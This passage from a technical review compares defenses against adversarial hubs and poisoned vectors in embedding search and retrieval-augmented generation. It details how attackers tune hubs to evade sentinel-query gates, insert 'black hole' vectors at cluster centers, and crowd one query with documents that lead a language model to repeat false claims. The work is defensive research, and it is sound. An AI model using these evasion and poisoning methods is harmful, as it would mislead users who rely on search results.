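On a laptop, scoring an item took 0.18 milliseconds and updating the thresholds took 0.72, together 3.1% of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add a document. Encoding took most of the rest. With a faster encoder, the gate would account for a larger share, about 14% at the 3.4 milliseconds per image quoted earlier for CLIP, but it would still add only 15 minutes per million images. The time per item does not grow with the index, because each sentinel keeps a list of its 50 best matches and rarely has to search the whole index again.

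### Popular items as false alarms

The gate also flagged 86% of natural hubs, which Pathak and Sharma define as the 1% of documents that appear most often in search results. These hubs make up roughly 70% of the false alarms, because they account for 0.86% of all documents and the gate flags 1.2% of a random sample. In a second collection, of general web and encyclopedia text, the gate flagged 94% of natural hubs.

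Quarantining these items would remove some useful results. In the bird photograph search, a natural hub came first for up to 100 queries and was relevant to about 28 of them. Pathak and Sharma conclude that the count can't distinguish natural from adversarial hubs, and suggest checking who supplied the item. Relying on the source alone would be impractical, though, because rejecting every document from an untrusted source would keep false alarms at 1% only if the operator already trusted the sources of 99% of legitimate documents.

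Their figures suggest a simpler remedy for the hubs that attract many queries, which is to raise the limit from 0.07% to 0.3%. Half of the natural hubs scored at most 0.11%, and 99% scored at most 0.29%, so the higher limit would admit nearly all of them. It would still catch the universal hubs on ImageBind, which rank first about 200 times as often as the strongest natural hub. It would give somewhat less protection against hubs that target a single topic, because these can attract far fewer queries.

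### How quiet a hub can be

To test how well an attacker could evade the gate, Pathak and Sharma optimized hubs to appear for queries on one topic while avoiding other queries. The weight λ controls how strongly the attack avoids other queries. The attacker's sample queries did not overlap with the sentinels.

| λ | Share of all queries reached | Share of the target topic reached | Recall of the gate |
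|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 93% | 1.000 |
| 2 | 6.6% | 59% | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 25% | 0.925 |
| 8 | 0.0% | 7% | 0.355 |
| 16 | 0.0% | 0% | 0.000 |

A hub that usually escapes the gate reaches only 7% of its own topic. The defender does much better here than against most adaptive attacks on purifiers and detectors, because the attacker must give up most of the benefit to avoid detection. But an attacker can upload several such hubs, and ten that each reached a different 7% of a topic would together cover 70% of it.

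The result also depends on the encoder. Pathak and Sharma repeated the test with five text encoders, and on one of them, E5-large, the gate caught only 58% of the topic-specific hubs.

### One count for everything, or one per topic

Habler and colleagues recommend scanning topic by topic. They planted ten topic-specific hubs along with 15 harmless items that matched queries on every subject. None of the ten highest-scoring items were adversarial, but a scan that used only queries on the target topic found all ten hubs. Pathak and Sharma reached the opposite conclusion. With each of the five encoders, a gate that computed a separate robust z-score for each topic caught no more hubs than a single count over all queries. With the encoder MiniLM, the per-topic gate also flagged 33% of the general documents.

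The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Cisco's test, the scan over all queries still had a ROC-AUC of 0.995, so a typical topic-specific hub outranked all but about 25 of the 5,000 normal items. But the 15 harmless items filled all ten places on the review list. A gate with a fixed limit has no such list, so one suspicious item can't push out another. Pathak and Sharma also ran Cisco's scanner on their own data, where it found every hub whether or not it scanned topics separately, so the comparison couldn't have shown a benefit from separating them.

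Pathak and Sharma attribute their result to the shape of the embedding space. Text embeddings tend to lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. With the encoder BGE-large, the center of a topic's queries has an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the center of all queries. A vector that moves toward one topic therefore also moves toward the others, so a hub that is prominent in its own topic also becomes visible in other topics.

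This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the average cosine with MiniLM is only 0.47 and separate topics didn't help there either. The low limit for quarantine, roughly four hits, may matter just as much. The collection has about 15 sentinel queries for each topic that has any, so a hub that appears for 59% of its topic would collect about nine hits there, and the gate would flag it even if it matched nothing else. Pathak and Sharma found an exception that fits both explanations. In a set of COVID-19 articles with only 50 queries, a hub could be effective within the topic and still evade both kinds of gate. That topic is far from the others in the embedding space and has few sentinels.

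### Concept-specific hubs in ImageBind

Nobody has published a test of the gate on an image–text encoder. ImageBind's text queries have an average cosine with each other of 0.219. The later paper *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) reports averages from 0.061 for MiniLM to 0.740 for E5-large, so ImageBind's queries are not unusually spread out. If the cone explained everything, a single count should therefore work on ImageBind too.

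The concept-specific hubs that Zhang and colleagues made for ImageBind allow a rough check. They aimed each hub at the mean embedding of a group of MS COCO captions. Some groups were all the captions containing a given word from a list of 100 words for visible things. The others were 1,000 clusters of captions with similar embeddings.

| Hub | Top ten, target queries | Top ten, all queries | First result, target queries | First result, all queries |
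|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at one word | 61.7% | 0.7% | 28.6% | 0.2% |
| Aimed at one cluster | 100% | 18.4% | 100% | 8.6% |
| Average image | – | 0.2% | – | 0.02% |

The cluster hubs behave as the geometric explanation predicts. Each cluster contains only about 25 captions, yet its hub appears for 18.4% of all queries. That is 92 times the average, so any reasonable limit on query counts would catch it.

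The word hubs do not fit the explanation. They appear for most of the queries they target but for only 0.7% of all queries, or 3.5 times the average. Pathak and Sharma's test set its limit at about seven times the average, so a typical word hub would pass undetected at the same multiple. It also ranks first less often than some harmless images do, for about 50 of the 25,000 queries, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. Pathak and Sharma's own hubs had to appear for 6.6% of all queries to cover 59% of a topic. The word hubs cover slightly more of their target queries while appearing for about a tenth of that share of all queries, although their objective had no term for avoiding other queries.

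The comparison is only approximate, because the right limit depends on how much the counts of normal images vary, and MS COCO has far fewer items. A word is also a narrower target than a topic. Still, counting by topic looks more useful for image search than Pathak and Sharma's results suggest. Over all queries, a word hub differs from the average image by a factor of 3.5. But if 100 giraffe photographs shared the ten places equally among captions containing "giraffe", each would appear for 10% of those queries, and a hub at 61.7% would be easy to see. The operator would, however, have to choose the topics without knowing which word an attacker will pick.

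Query normalization lowers the scores of items that closely match many typical queries. It reduced the share of queries with a universal hub as the first result from 85% to 0%. However, word hubs were still the first result for 22.9% of the queries they targeted, and cluster hubs for 95.3%.

### Black holes in vector databases

The count also depends on where the sample queries come from. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an attack that writes vectors straight into a database, without finding an image or text that produces them. An attacker can do this when, for example, an operator downloads a public dataset that already includes embeddings.

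The attack uses the empty space in the middle of a set of embeddings. If points are spread independently over many dimensions with a total variance of m, the distance between two of them is about √(2m), but their distance to the center is only about √m. A vector placed at the center is therefore closer to most points than their real neighbors are. This advantage shrinks as the database grows, because each point is more likely to have a very close neighbor. Li and colleagues counter this by dividing the database into more than 3,000 clusters and placing vectors at the center of each. With malicious vectors equal to 1% of the database, placing them at a single center captured about 30% of the top-ten places, while placing them at the cluster centers captured up to about 80%.

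In a second version, the attacker cannaccess the stored vectors. Instead, they collect queries from public datasets, encode them with the same model, cluster them, and use the cluster centers. On a collection of 138 million documents, this version took 82% of the top-ten places, compared with 64% for the version that used the stored vectors.

Li and colleagues tested three ways of changing the embeddings to reduce hubs, and a filter that counts hits. The filter samples 0.1% of the vectors in each cluster as search probes and removes every vector that appears in the results more than twice as often as the median among vectors with at least one hit. The table shows the attacker's share of top-ten results in three text collections. R@10 measures how well the search still works for genuine items.

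| Defense | Attack built from | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | R@10, genuine items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | stored vectors | 77% | 55% | 53% | – |
| Z-score normalization | stored vectors | 83% | 65% | 69% | 86–90% |
| Centering and rescaling | stored vectors | 2% | 12% | 10% | 59–77% |
| noHub | stored vectors | 1% | 14% | 47% | 5–11% |
| Hit-count filter | stored vectors | 7% | 2% | 2% | 95–96% |
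| None | public queries | 93% | 39% | 81% | – |
| Hit-count filter | public queries | 92% | 17% | 68% | 95–96% |

Z-score normalization strengthens the attack. Centering, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales the result to length 1, stops most of the attack but loses a quarter to two-fifths of the genuine results. noHub, which computes new embeddings designed to avoid hubs, makes the search nearly useless. The hit-count filter works very well against the attack built from stored vectors, but on two of the three collections it removes little of the attack built from public queries.

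The filter fails there because its probes are documents, while the malicious vectors lie near users' questions. Questions and documents occupy somewhat different regions even in a text-only space. Counting with real queries would probably expose these vectors. On HotpotQA, 1% of the vectors take up 93% of the places in the search results, so each appears about 93 times as often as the average item.

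The mismatch should be worse in image search, where the modality gap separates the text queries from the stored images. Based on the cosines in the first section, an ImageBind hub has a cosine of about 0.392/0.454 = 0.86 with the center of the text queries, while a random image has a cosine of about 0.03 with it. If the rest of the hub's embedding is unrelated to images, the hub's cosine with a random image is about 0.86 × 0.03, or 0.03, while images average 0.29 with each other. A scan that used stored images as queries could therefore give the hub almost no hits, even though it appears for nearly every text query. Cisco's scanner takes its default queries from the index, so an operator of a text-to-image search should supply real text queries instead.

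Computing all embeddings from the original files is also a simple defense against malicious vectors written directly into a database. Li and colleagues note that re-encoding with a new model removes these vectors but consider it too expensive to do often. For a newly downloaded dataset, an operator would have to do it only once. Re-encoding perturbed images with the same encoder doesn't help, because it will produce the same hub again.

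### Many quiet items around one query

An illusion aimed at a single text is the hardest kind to detect by counting queries, because it needs to appear in the results for only one. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma tested their own gate against text documents that each targeted a single query. For 51% of target queries, the gate admitted a document with exactly the same embedding as the query. For most of the rest, it admitted the document after a small shift away from the center of all queries. A typical shifted document still had a cosine similarity of 0.986 with its target.

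Ten such documents took all ten places in the target query's results. When a language model answered questions from these results, it repeated the attacker's false claim for 88% of the targets. The gate let the documents through because each one appeared in the results for very few sentinel queries.

An operator could look for groups of similar uploads instead of single loud ones. Pathak and Sharma added two checks of this type, and an attacker who spread the documents slightly farther apart still held 4.5 of the ten places on average. They also state a general limit. For any test that sees only the uploaded embeddings and the sentinels,

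share of attacks caught − share of legitimate uploads flagged ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that attacks and legitimate uploads give to any one outcome. If attacks look just like specialist uploads on a rare topic, TV is close to zero and no such test can work. A classifier trained on thousands of examples caught only 4.2% of attacks at 1% false alarms.

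That figure depends on what counts as a legitimate upload. The classifier perfectly separated attacks from real groups of documents in their natural positions. It failed only when Pathak and Sharma moved real groups to the unusual directions where the gate admits attacks. They argue that specialist uploads would lie there, but they did not collect any to check. If such uploads are rare on a site, an admission check could do much better than 4.2%.

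Their alternative works only after users start searching. It flags a group of recently added items if they dominate the results of one query and hardly any other query returns them, since real specialist material should appear for a range of related queries. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, it caught every attack with a 1% false alarm rate, but the attacks were not designed to evade it. Pathak and Sharma point out that an attacker could add the items slowly enough that they no longer count as recent, or submit artificial queries to make them look popular.
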